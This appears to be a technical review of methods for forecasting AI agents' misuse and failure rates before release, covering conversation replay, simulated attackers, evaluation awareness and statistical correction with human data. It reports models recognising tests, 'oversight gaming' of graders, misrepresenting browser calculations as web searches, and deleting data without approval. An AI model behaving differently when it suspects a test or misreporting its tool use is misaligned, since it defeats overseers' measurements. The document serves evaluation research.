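In the best-known result, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the selected prompts. These cases cover three releases and only the categories for which selected prompts exist. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

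The difference between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three concern extremism, where no model failed on any selected prompt, so the baseline could predict neither a rise nor a fall. The other two concern violent wrongdoing, where the baseline predicted a rise and the real rate fell. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7.

A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 14 cases where the change was smaller, replay was right in 8 and the selected prompts in 9, which is little better than chance. Over all 27 cases, replay was right 74% of the time and the selected prompts 59%.

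Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and any method that gets this rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast.

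The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Replay forecast | Forecast from selected prompts | Previous model's rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | none | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | none | 267.7 | 322.3 |
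| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | none | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The GPT-5.4 forecasts for the two kinds of wrongdoing were very accurate, but the same method had done much worse one release earlier. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that violent wrongdoing would fall to 6.2 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 24.9. One good result is therefore weak evidence that replay can forecast misuse reliably.

Replay's worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the model does sums with its browser tool but passes this off as a web search. Replay forecast a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the real rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The method did better at discovering this fault than at measuring it. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release if OpenAI had been running the audit then.

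Replay did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* against the observed rate *q* with

loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). It won 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong, and only 3 of the other 9. Common faults dominate this average. Without fabricated facts, replay would have come out ahead, and without lying about tools, it would have fallen much further behind.

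Replay had a lower loss than the selected prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and the average difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, and they disclose why. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, then improved the pipeline and registered new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use but before they had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected an error that had weakened the baseline. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

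The typical error was still small by the standards of this field. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) measures error as the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, after adding half a case to every count so that a rate of zero doesn't make the ratio infinite. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The mean was 1.75. For a shop with 75 successful misuse attempts in a million sessions, an error of 1.75 would mean a forecast of about 43 or 131. That would be far more useful than a forecast that is uncertain by a factor of ten because nobody knows how often customers attack, but a shop can't assume its own forecast would be as accurate.

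People without access to a company's logs can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts had a mean error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so it is perhaps surprising that they predicted anything about models released two years later. An outside auditor normally can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for deceptive behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

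### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people now have different conversations. Replaying the new model on its own real conversations separates these causes:

*r*(X→Y) / *r*(X) = [*r*(X→Y) / *r*(X→X)] × [*r*(X→X) / *r*(X)]

The first factor on the right compares old and new conversations in the same replay environment, so it isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares replay with reality on the same conversations, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The two errors can cancel. For example, if the real rate is 10 and replay gives 5 on the new conversations and 10 on the old ones, the forecast is exactly right, even though one factor is 2 and the other is 1/2.

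For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the real product's. They have since fixed it. OpenAI has also used replay before a release, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still calls the method experimental and warns of "significant biases", because replayed and real rates for GPT-5.4 differed even on the same conversations.

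The change in conversations mattered less, but the test was easy in this respect because the models were successive versions of one product, released within a few months of each other. Even so, the rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues take this as a reason to replay only the most recent conversations, though changes to the product's instructions may explain part of the variation. A shop that lets its agent issue refunds for the first time faces a much larger change in conversations, because few customers will have tried to talk the old agent into a refund it couldn't give.

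### Replaying conversations with agents

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on what its tools return. An unreleased model with access to the real tools could delete files or leak data during the test, so Williams and colleagues had another model, the tool simulator, make up the tools' responses. They tried this on roughly 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. The employees were doing their jobs, so the experiment concerns ordinary use, not misuse.

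The simulator had four aids: the tool outputs from the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time in which it could execute commands, a way to look up past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then received the opening of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

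A judge that can't tell the endings apart may be a poor judge. Williams and colleagues tried to guard against this by improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's in turn, over eight rounds. Two other tests by OpenAI gave slightly lower win rates for the simulated run, 47.5% in the test before the release of GPT-5.5 and 42.6% in the one that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, where a newer model was the judge.

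A realistic tool response can also be wrong in the one detail that decides the outcome. Suppose a customer lies about when his coat arrived. If the old agent looked up the order, the simulator can repeat the true delivery date. But if the old agent accepted the customer's claim and the new one checks it, the original run doesn't contain the true date. The simulator then needs the shop's order records as they were on that day, or it has to invent a date, which will determine whether the new agent refunds him. Copying a database is easier than copying the whole internet, so a shop may find it easier than a coding service to simulate tool responses accurately.

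OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 runs with Astra and 73 with Sol. OpenAI regards the result as a signal about internal use, not a measure of safety outside the company.

### Whether a model can recognise a test

Replay may have another advantage over tests with simulated users, because real conversations don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested, or can do so when asked. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real customer, which would make the attack success rate too low. Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, and Williams and colleagues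 adopted their method.

GPT-5.2 produced replies in real use, in replayed conversations and in six kinds of conventional test, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to scheme. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 then read each complete run and classified it as real or a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. The conventional tests had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

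To measure how often the model thinks about being tested without being asked, Williams and colleagues also had monitors read its reasoning. In tests of alignment, which examine whether a model pursues goals its developers don't want, the model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. "Metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about oversight, occurred in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

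None of the six kinds of test used a simulated customer trying to cheat. The closest evidence comes from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, writes the user's messages and makes up the tools' responses. Petri's scenarios include cooperation with misuse, but in many of them the user does nothing wrong.

Researchers measure the realism of such runs by showing a model one Petri run and one real conversation and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the Petri run. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this rate by having the auditor revise every message. A copy of the target model criticised each draft and chose the version that looked most like real use. In the most thorough setting, the auditor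 developed four drafts in parallel and revised each twice.

| Target model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the best result is well short of 50%. The dramatic scenarios are only part of the reason, because the simulated surroundings were recognisable even when the task was genuine. Ahlqvist and colleagues started the auditor from the first message of a real, mundane coding session and compared the result with the original. With either of their techniques alone, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%.

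The win rate is also sensitive to how transcripts are presented. *Measuring eval awareness*, which used two Anthropic models as judges, found that the same transcript can win or lose depending on whether it comes first or second. The judges also became less certain about a test they had correctly identified alone when they saw it beside another transcript. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and the ability to identify a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. For current models, these bounds are very far apart.

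A forecast of misuse should compare simulated attacks with real attacks rather than with ordinary conversations, because real attacks can look like tests too. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, and it tended to judge the ones with harmful requests the least realistic. The effect was weaker with Gemini 3 Pro as judge. When Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered harmful requests from WildChat, they said they suspected a test about 1% of the time. An agent that refuses a simulated adversarial user because the scene looks staged might refuse some real ones for the same reason, and to that extent its suspicion doesn't bias the estimate.

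### Whether suspicion changes what the agent does

Recognising a test matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour. Let *A* be the share of attacks in which the agent suspects a test, and let *f₁* and *f₀* be the rates at which it gives way with and without that suspicion. The success rate is then

*A* × *f₁* + (1 − *A*) × *f₀*

If the attacks are otherwise the same, the gap between the test result and the rate in real use is

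(*A* in the test − *A* in real use) × (*f₁* − *f₀*)

Suppose the shop's agent suspects a test in half of the simulated attacks and 5% of the real ones. It complies with 5% of attacks when it suspects a test and 15% when it doesn't. Attacks would then succeed 10% of the time in the simulation and 14.5% of the time in real use. If suspicion didn't change how often the agent complied, the two rates would be equal even if it recognised every test.

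The difference *f₁* − *f₀* can also be positive. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026) distinguishes two beliefs. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act more recklessly because nothing real seems to be at stake, so the test would overestimate misbehaviour. A shop's agent, for example, might grant a refund more readily if it believes the refund is imaginary. A model that thinks somebody is examining its alignment may act more carefully, and the shop's agent might then refuse the refund, so the test would underestimate misbehaviour.

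Making tests more realistic has had mixed effects on measured misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. In coding tasks that tempted the model to cheat, this raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that filtering out implausible messages and rewriting scenarios together cut spoken suspicion by a median of 47.3% on Claude models, while rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. Several models took less unrequested action, probably because they missed the temptation, which was harder to notice in the realistic versions. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a similar tool for testing Gemini agents, where more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to almost zero.

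Ahlqvist and colleagues found that misbehaviour rose in three of their four models and fell in GPT-5.5. After reading the transcripts, they attributed these changes mainly to the revised messages being different attacks, rather than to suspicion. In standard Petri runs, the auditor often announced the harm and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the revised runs, a plausible person made the harmful request during routine work, after a gradual approach, and the model often complied even though it had noted the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 had been the most willing to comply with blunt requests, which the revised runs no longer contained. A higher success rate in a more realistic test may therefore mean that the simulated user's requests were more persuasive.

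To isolate the effect of suspicion, a tester would have to keep the customer's words identical and change only the clues that suggest a test, for instance by replacing an implausible order number with a real one. Comparing runs in which the agent voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't is easier but less reliable, because scenes that arouse suspicion are often also more blatant. OpenAI made a similar comparison with the replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although suspicion that Astra didn't voice still could.

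OpenAI now also separately counts "oversight gaming", the part of metagaming in which the model appears to act on its thoughts about graders or monitors in a way that undermines what the test should measure. The count relies on another model's interpretation of the tested model's reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't establish cause. In tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

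### Attackers in a replayed conversation

Replay keeps the user's words fixed, which causes more trouble with cheats than with honest customers. Suppose 100 customers ask for a refund they aren't owed. The old agent pays 60 of them at once and refuses the other 40, who each try once more with a better story. The new agent refuses every first request but accepts half of the better stories. The log contains 100 first requests and 40 second ones, so replay predicts 20 undeserved refunds. After release, the new agent refuses all 100 customers at first. If they all try again with a better story, 50 get refunds.

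Replay can also overestimate misuse. If the old agent refused 100 cheats three times each, and the new one pays at the first request, replaying every message produces 300 refunds, although only 100 customers were asking. Counting conversations instead of replies would fix this error but not the previous one, because no log contains the better stories that the 60 customers whom the old agent paid might have told after a refusal.

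Williams and colleagues scored only the next reply. They report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments, but those estimates were for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. People who want help with homework rarely change tactics after a refusal, so scoring one reply may reduce accuracy only a little for them and much more for people trying to misuse the model. A grader that sees only one reply would also miss a harmful aim that somebody spreads over several sessions, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did.

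The study also excluded most of the settings that matter here. It left out the API, which other companies use to build their own agents, and ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A shop's customer-service agent would normally run through the API. People who misuse AI may be more likely than others to use Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data. The coding experiment did involve agents, but its users were OpenAI's own staff.

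OpenAI also doesn't expect replay to measure harms that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Replay can't anticipate tricks invented after release either. If customers discover that a certain story always works and share it online, the story will become common in the logs only after the damage has begun.

The main limit of the 92% against 54% result is that it comes from a comparison with selected prompts, so it doesn't show how well simulated attackers would forecast. The selected prompts are real messages that once caused a failure, and they can't respond to the agent. A simulated attacker's ability to respond might make its forecasts better than those from the prompts, but its invented goals and excess patience might make them worse.

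OpenAI may already have most of the data needed to test whether simulated users predict real failure rates. Its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra report tests in which "adversarial user simulations" hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Williams and colleagues tracked the same three subjects in real use, where GPT-5.4 had between 3.7 and 32.1 faults per 100,000 replies. OpenAI could run the simulated users against several released models and check whether the models that fail more often in simulation also fail more often in real use. At present it says only that error rates in the simulated conversations don't represent average traffic. A good match would be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that simulations can estimate misuse, because these simulated users behave more like people in difficulty than like people attempting misuse.

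A test can also combine replay with simulated users. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026) that replays real sessions with an agent and adds a test prompt at the end, which makes the test nearly as realistic as a genuine conversation. A shop could similarly replay a real customer's session through the order number and first complaint, then have a simulated cheat take over. The agent would have fewer clues that it was facing a test, and the cheat could still react to a refusal. But the shop would again choose how often the cheat appears and what he asks for, so it would lose the true frequencies that replay provides.

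## Correcting simulated estimates with human and field data

A developer who can run a thousand simulated attacks but only a hundred human ones can use the human results either to make the simulator more realistic or to correct its estimates. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares these strategies in social science, where researchers increasingly use language models in place of people. It argues that a more realistic simulator may still have systematic biases, whereas a statistical correction removes bias as long as its assumptions hold. In one study it reviews, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulated attacker could similarly succeed where people do, but also in many cases where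 they fail.

### A small human sample and a large simulated one

Statisticians call the correction prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many cheap predictions, building on an older technique from survey sampling. They tried it on data from fields such as proteomics and astronomy, not on attackers, but the arithmetic carries over. People attack the agent in a small random sample of scenarios. The simulator attacks it in the same scenarios and in a much larger set. The developer then calculates

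estimate = *H* + λ × (*S* − *S′*)

where *H* is people's success rate, *S* the simulator's rate on the large set and *S′* its rate on the scenarios that people also tried. The original method always used λ = 1, which amounts to taking the simulator's large-sample rate and subtracting its average error. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added the adjustable weight because full correction can give a less precise answer than the human data alone. With λ = 0, the simulator has no influence.

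Suppose simulated attackers succeed in 40% of 1,000 scenarios. In 100 further scenarios, people succeed in 22 and simulated attackers in 38, and both succeed in 18 of the same ones. Full correction gives 22% + (40% − 38%) = 24%. Let *Y* be 1 if a person succeeds in a scenario and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be the same for the simulator. With *n* human-tested scenarios and *N* others, the standard error is the square root of

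Var(*Y* − λ*F*)/*n* + λ² × Var(*F*)/*N*

| Estimate | Weight λ | Success rate | Standard error, in points | Worth how many human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 0 | 22.0% | 4.1 | 100 |
| Full correction | 1 | 24.0% | 4.9 | 72 |
| Best weight | 0.37 | 22.7% | 3.7 | 126 |

Full correction makes the estimate worse because people and the simulator disagree in 24 of the 100 scenarios, so the differences between them vary more than the human results do. The weight that minimises the standard error is

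λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*F*)]

or about 0.37 here. Full correction beats the human sample only when this best weight is above one half.

A thousand simulated attacks are therefore worth about 26 extra human ones. If ρ is the correlation between human and simulated success across scenarios, the combined data are worth

*n* / [1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)]

human tests. In the example ρ is 0.48. People succeeded in 18 of the 38 scenarios where the simulator did, but in only 4 of the 62 where it failed, so knowing the simulator's result helps to predict the human one. If all 22 human successes had fallen on scenarios where the simulator also succeeded, the simulated data would have been worth 72 extra human tests. With an overlap of only 8, roughly what chance would produce, they would have been worth nothing. The success rates are 22% and 38% in all three cases, so the gain depends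 on whether people and the simulator succeed in the same scenarios, not on how close their averages are.

Even an unlimited number of simulated scenarios would raise the gain only from 26 to 30 human tests. Repeating each scenario can help more, because one simulated conversation is a noisy measure of how vulnerable the agent is. If half the variation in simulated outcomes comes from chance differences between runs of the same scenario, averaging five runs of each scenario would raise the gain to about 53 human tests.

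Estimating the best weight from the same 100 human tests adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method is therefore guaranteed to do no worse than the human data alone only when samples are large. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 with 100 human tests and 0.24 with 20. These thresholds are only rough guides here, because successes and failures are not normally distributed. Using the same data twice also tends to make the margin of error too narrow, so the 3.7 points in the example are slightly optimistic. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the human sample and using each half to choose the weight for the other. A developer could also fix the weight in advance from a pilot study. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to model evaluation,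 notes that the estimate then stays unbiased even if the simulator is biased.

The formula can also help developers plan how many human tests to run. Measuring a success rate of 22% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 430 human tests, or about 330 if the developer also has a very large simulated sample whose results have a correlation of 0.48 with the human results. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for such calculations.

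This correction assumes that both sets of scenarios are drawn at random from the same pool. It isn't valid if the developer gives people the most interesting scenarios, or tunes the simulator on the human results and then uses those results for the correction. Even when the correction is valid, the 22.7% estimates how often the recruited people would succeed across the tester's pool of scenarios. The real-world rate could differ because the pool may not have a realistic mix of goals and recruited attackers are imperfect stand-ins for real misusers.

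Real attempts from a company's logs could replace the human sample. For each one, the simulator would pursue the same goal against the same version of the agent. But the logged attempts would have to be a random sample of all attempts. If the company notices failed attempts more often than successful ones, *H* will be too low, and the correction will make an accurate simulated estimate too low as well.

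### Simulators built from real conversations

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the simulator itself more realistic. They took 7,311 people's conversations with GPT-4o from a large release of WildChat and had GPT-4o write a profile of each person's habits. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, such as to use lowercase letters or ask for more examples when dissatisfied, each illustrated with the person's own words. This produced 7,275 profiles that testers can add to a simulator's instructions.

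To test fidelity, GPT-4o played the user in 600 real conversations, with and without a profile of the original user. It also judged whether each simulated conversation matched the original in five respects. The profile raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Subject knowledge matched 93% of the time with or without the profile, which inflates both figures. In the other four respects, including writing style and patience, the profile raised the average from 6.9% to 33.3%, so about two-thirds of comparisons still failed.

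Even this gain may be overstated. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations that came from the conversation under test, but in 530 of the 600 cases they kept commands that GPT-4o had derived at least partly from that conversation. The test therefore mostly shows that a model can follow a description of how somebody behaved, which is easier than predicting how that person will behave next time.

Zhu and colleagues also gave randomly chosen profiles to six models playing the customer in τ-bench. The agent's average success rate dropped by 3.2 percentage points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in the retail tasks, and they present these drops as the effect of realistic friction. But changing which profile went with which task moved a model's result by an average of 8.0 points in airline and 5.9 in retail, and they concede that small effects are unreliable. Treating the six models as independent gives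 standard errors of about 2.5 and 3.1 points for the average drops, so neither drop is distinguishable from zero. The study also had no people attempt these tasks, so the lower success rates aren't evidence of greater accuracy.

The study's finding about written instructions is more useful for testing misuse. Many τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer how to feel or behave, and models exaggerate these instructions to very different degrees. When told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o just said it was upset. Removing these instructions raised the agent's average success rate in the retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, twice the effect of adding profiles. A simulated cheat whose instructions call him aggressive or cunning may likewise become a caricature that varies with the model playing him.

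*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains a model, UserLM, to write the user's side of a conversation instead of asking an assistant to imitate a user. UserLM is given an intent and pursues it over several turns. The paper argues that assistants simulate users poorly, and that the problem gets worse as assistants get better. Mehri and colleagues provide mixed evidence. In a preliminary experiment on writing, a small Qwen model behaved more like real users before its assistant training than after. But on coding, GPT-5.4 was closer to real users than either of its smaller versions. UserLM-8b, which led on writing, was well behind GPT-5.4 on coding, where its divergence from real users was 0.349, compared with 0.248 for GPT-5.4.

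Neither simulator has been shown to reproduce malicious users. RealUserSim starts from conversations labelled non-toxic in WildChat, and its profiles describe how people write but not what they want. In one airline task, the simulated customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. When given the profile of a hesitant person, it agreed to cancel at the first attempt. If a simulated attacker gave in this early in a misuse test, the test would count the agent as having resisted an attack that the simulator barely attempted.

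UserLM accepts a dishonest intent like any other input. It may refuse to play a dishonest user less often than an assistant model does, because it was trained to write users' messages instead of an assistant's, but this would need testing. Even if it never refused, there is little reason to expect that training on general chats taught it how people cheat a shop.

A developer could instead build profiles from the conversations of customers it has caught cheating. These profiles would overrepresent clumsy cheats, who are easier to detect, but they would at least come from the right population. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which uses RealUserSim as a baseline, notes that profiles drawn from WildChat describe people outside the datasets used as its targets. Randomly mixing existing simulators helps only a little with ordinary users, and it can't add dishonest behaviour that none of them produces.

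### Estimating rare failures

Prediction-powered inference adds little when real attackers rarely succeed. Suppose people succeed in 1% of scenarios and the simulator in 40%. Even if the simulator succeeds in every scenario where people do, the correlation between their results can't exceed about 0.12, and adding the simulated results improves precision only as much as running one or two extra human tests per hundred. If people succeed in none of 100 scenarios, the estimated weight on the simulated results is zero and the method returns the human rate of zero.

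One remedy is to sample more heavily where failures are likely, then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the shop with 500 misuse attempts in a million sessions, the detector flags 82 of the attempts and about 1,000 honest sessions. Reviewers can read every flagged session. The detector misses the other 418 attempts, which are spread over 999,000 sessions, about one in 2,400. Reviewers would have to read about 60,000 unflagged sessions to find 25 attempts and estimate the number missed with a standard error of 20%.

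A more lenient detector reduces the number of sessions reviewers must read to find missing attempts. Suppose it marks another 20,000 sessions, which contain 350 of the missing attempts. Reviewers who read a random 2,000 of them will find about 35, and each counts as ten because they read one session in ten. The resulting estimate of 350 has a standard error of just under 60. But the other 68 missing attempts are in the 979,000 sessions that neither detector marked. A random sample of 2,000 of these would probably contain none, which would establish only that fewer than about 1,500 attempts remain, with 95% confidence. Oversampling the marked sessions gives a precise total only if they contain nearly all the attempts, and checking that they do requires reading many unmarked sessions.

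Simulated results can also make human tests more informative by helping to choose which scenarios people attack. In the earlier example, the most efficient plan would assign about 58 of the 100 human tests to scenarios where the simulator succeeded and the rest to scenarios where it failed. After reweighting, the simulated results would be worth about 40 extra human tests instead of 26.

Figures from a sample that overrepresents one group can mislead unless they are reweighted. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that use add-on skills, people checked equal numbers of runs that the study's judges had labeled successes and failures. They agreed with 98% of the labels from the judge used in the final evaluation, and every disagreement was a false success, so about 4% of the judged successes were wrong. If that judge labels 10% of all runs as successes, it mislabels only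 about 0.4% of all runs, but its success rate is still about 4% too high in relative terms.

The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues is an alternative to oversampling. Let *p*(*n*) be the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous query one would expect among *n*. Under fairly general conditions, for large *n*,

−ln *p*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries works 0.1% of the time and the most dangerous of 1,000 works 1% of the time. If *p* is this success rate, −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will work about 5% of the time and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 13%.

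They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with up to 100,000 queries for each substance. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than ten. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter because they create false confidence. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers.

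To apply this method to a simulated customer, a tester would have to repeat whole conversations many times. Repeating a thousand scenarios 100 times each would take 100,000 conversations, and a scenario with a 0.1% chance of success would still usually show no successes. The extrapolation also assumes that the mix of queries stays the same, and Jones and colleagues did not check it against real misusers or beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They suggest continuing the measurements after release, which would at least replace invented queries with real ones.

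### A protocol for checking a forecast

A developer can test any of these corrections by comparing a forecast with what happens. Before release, the developer should record the predicted success rate for each goal with a margin of error, along with the versions of the agent and simulator, the mix of goals, the limit on attempts and the judge. If the forecast leads the developer to strengthen the agent, the developer needs to rerun the test and record a new forecast, because the old one will look too high even if it was accurate for the original agent.

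OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is the closest precedent for this. Besides forecasting the rates of known faults, it registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of traffic. A shop could likewise predict that no unfamiliar trick will account for more than a stated share of undeserved refunds, which would test whether its simulated customers cover the tactics people use.

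The next step is to have people attack the agent in a random sample of the simulator's scenarios, with the same information and number of attempts as the simulator. *PRISM-X* (2026) did something similar with ordinary users. It ran a simulated experiment alongside a human study of personalised models, with GPT-4o playing each participant from a personal profile. In one condition, GPT-4o ranked four conversations that the participant had held. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them. Only the second condition tests the whole simulation, because the first reuses the participant's conversations. A misuse study should also have the simulator conduct its own attacks rather than predict the outcomes of human ones.

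After release, the developer applies the same judge to live traffic. Switching judges can alter the measured success rate more than the change being studied. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight automated evaluators scored the same 1,040 responses to an established attack on chat models. They disagreed on only 112 responses, but their success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The cutoff also matters. With a single judge, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did. The frozen forecast therefore has to specify the cutoff as well as the judge.

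The same judge may make different mistakes before and after release. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense text may produce more false successes, because they make a model's answers incoherent in ways that mislead judges. Simulated customers write longer and tidier messages than real customers do, which could also affect a judge. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's verdicts in both settings.

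If the judge catches a share *t* of true successes and wrongly flags a share *e* of failures, the corrected success rate is

(measured rate − *e*) / (*t* − *e*)

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with 600 human labels. The judge missed 23.6% of true successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. Correcting for those errors raises a measured success rate of 15% to 17.1%, but lowers 3% to 0.9% and makes any rate below 2.3% negative. The judge missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so each goal needs its own correction. If the judge wrongly flagged the same share of failures in live traffic, a million sessions would produce about 23,000 false alarms, compared with 75 real successes in the shop's case. The shop should therefore rely on its payment records where it can.

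A small company may have too little traffic to test its forecast. With 75 successful attempts a year, chance alone makes the annual count vary by about 12%. With a tenth of the traffic, the expected count is 7.5, and a count of 11 would fit a forecast of 7.5 about as well as a forecast of 15.

The developer should publish the error for each goal, including the bad results, and divide it into parts. On the same mix of goals,

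simulated rate / real rate = (simulated rate / recruited rate) × (recruited rate / real rate)

If simulated attackers succeed 40% of the time, recruited attackers 22% and real attackers 15%, the simulated forecast is too high by a factor of 2.7. The difference between simulated and recruited attackers accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the difference between recruited and real attackers for a factor of 1.5. Prediction-powered inference can correct the first difference but not the second. OpenAI has published forecasts for ordinary chat traffic along with their errors, and PRISM-X pairs people with simulations of them. No study appears to have combined all these steps for deliberate misuse of an agent.

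### Privacy and the recruitment of attackers

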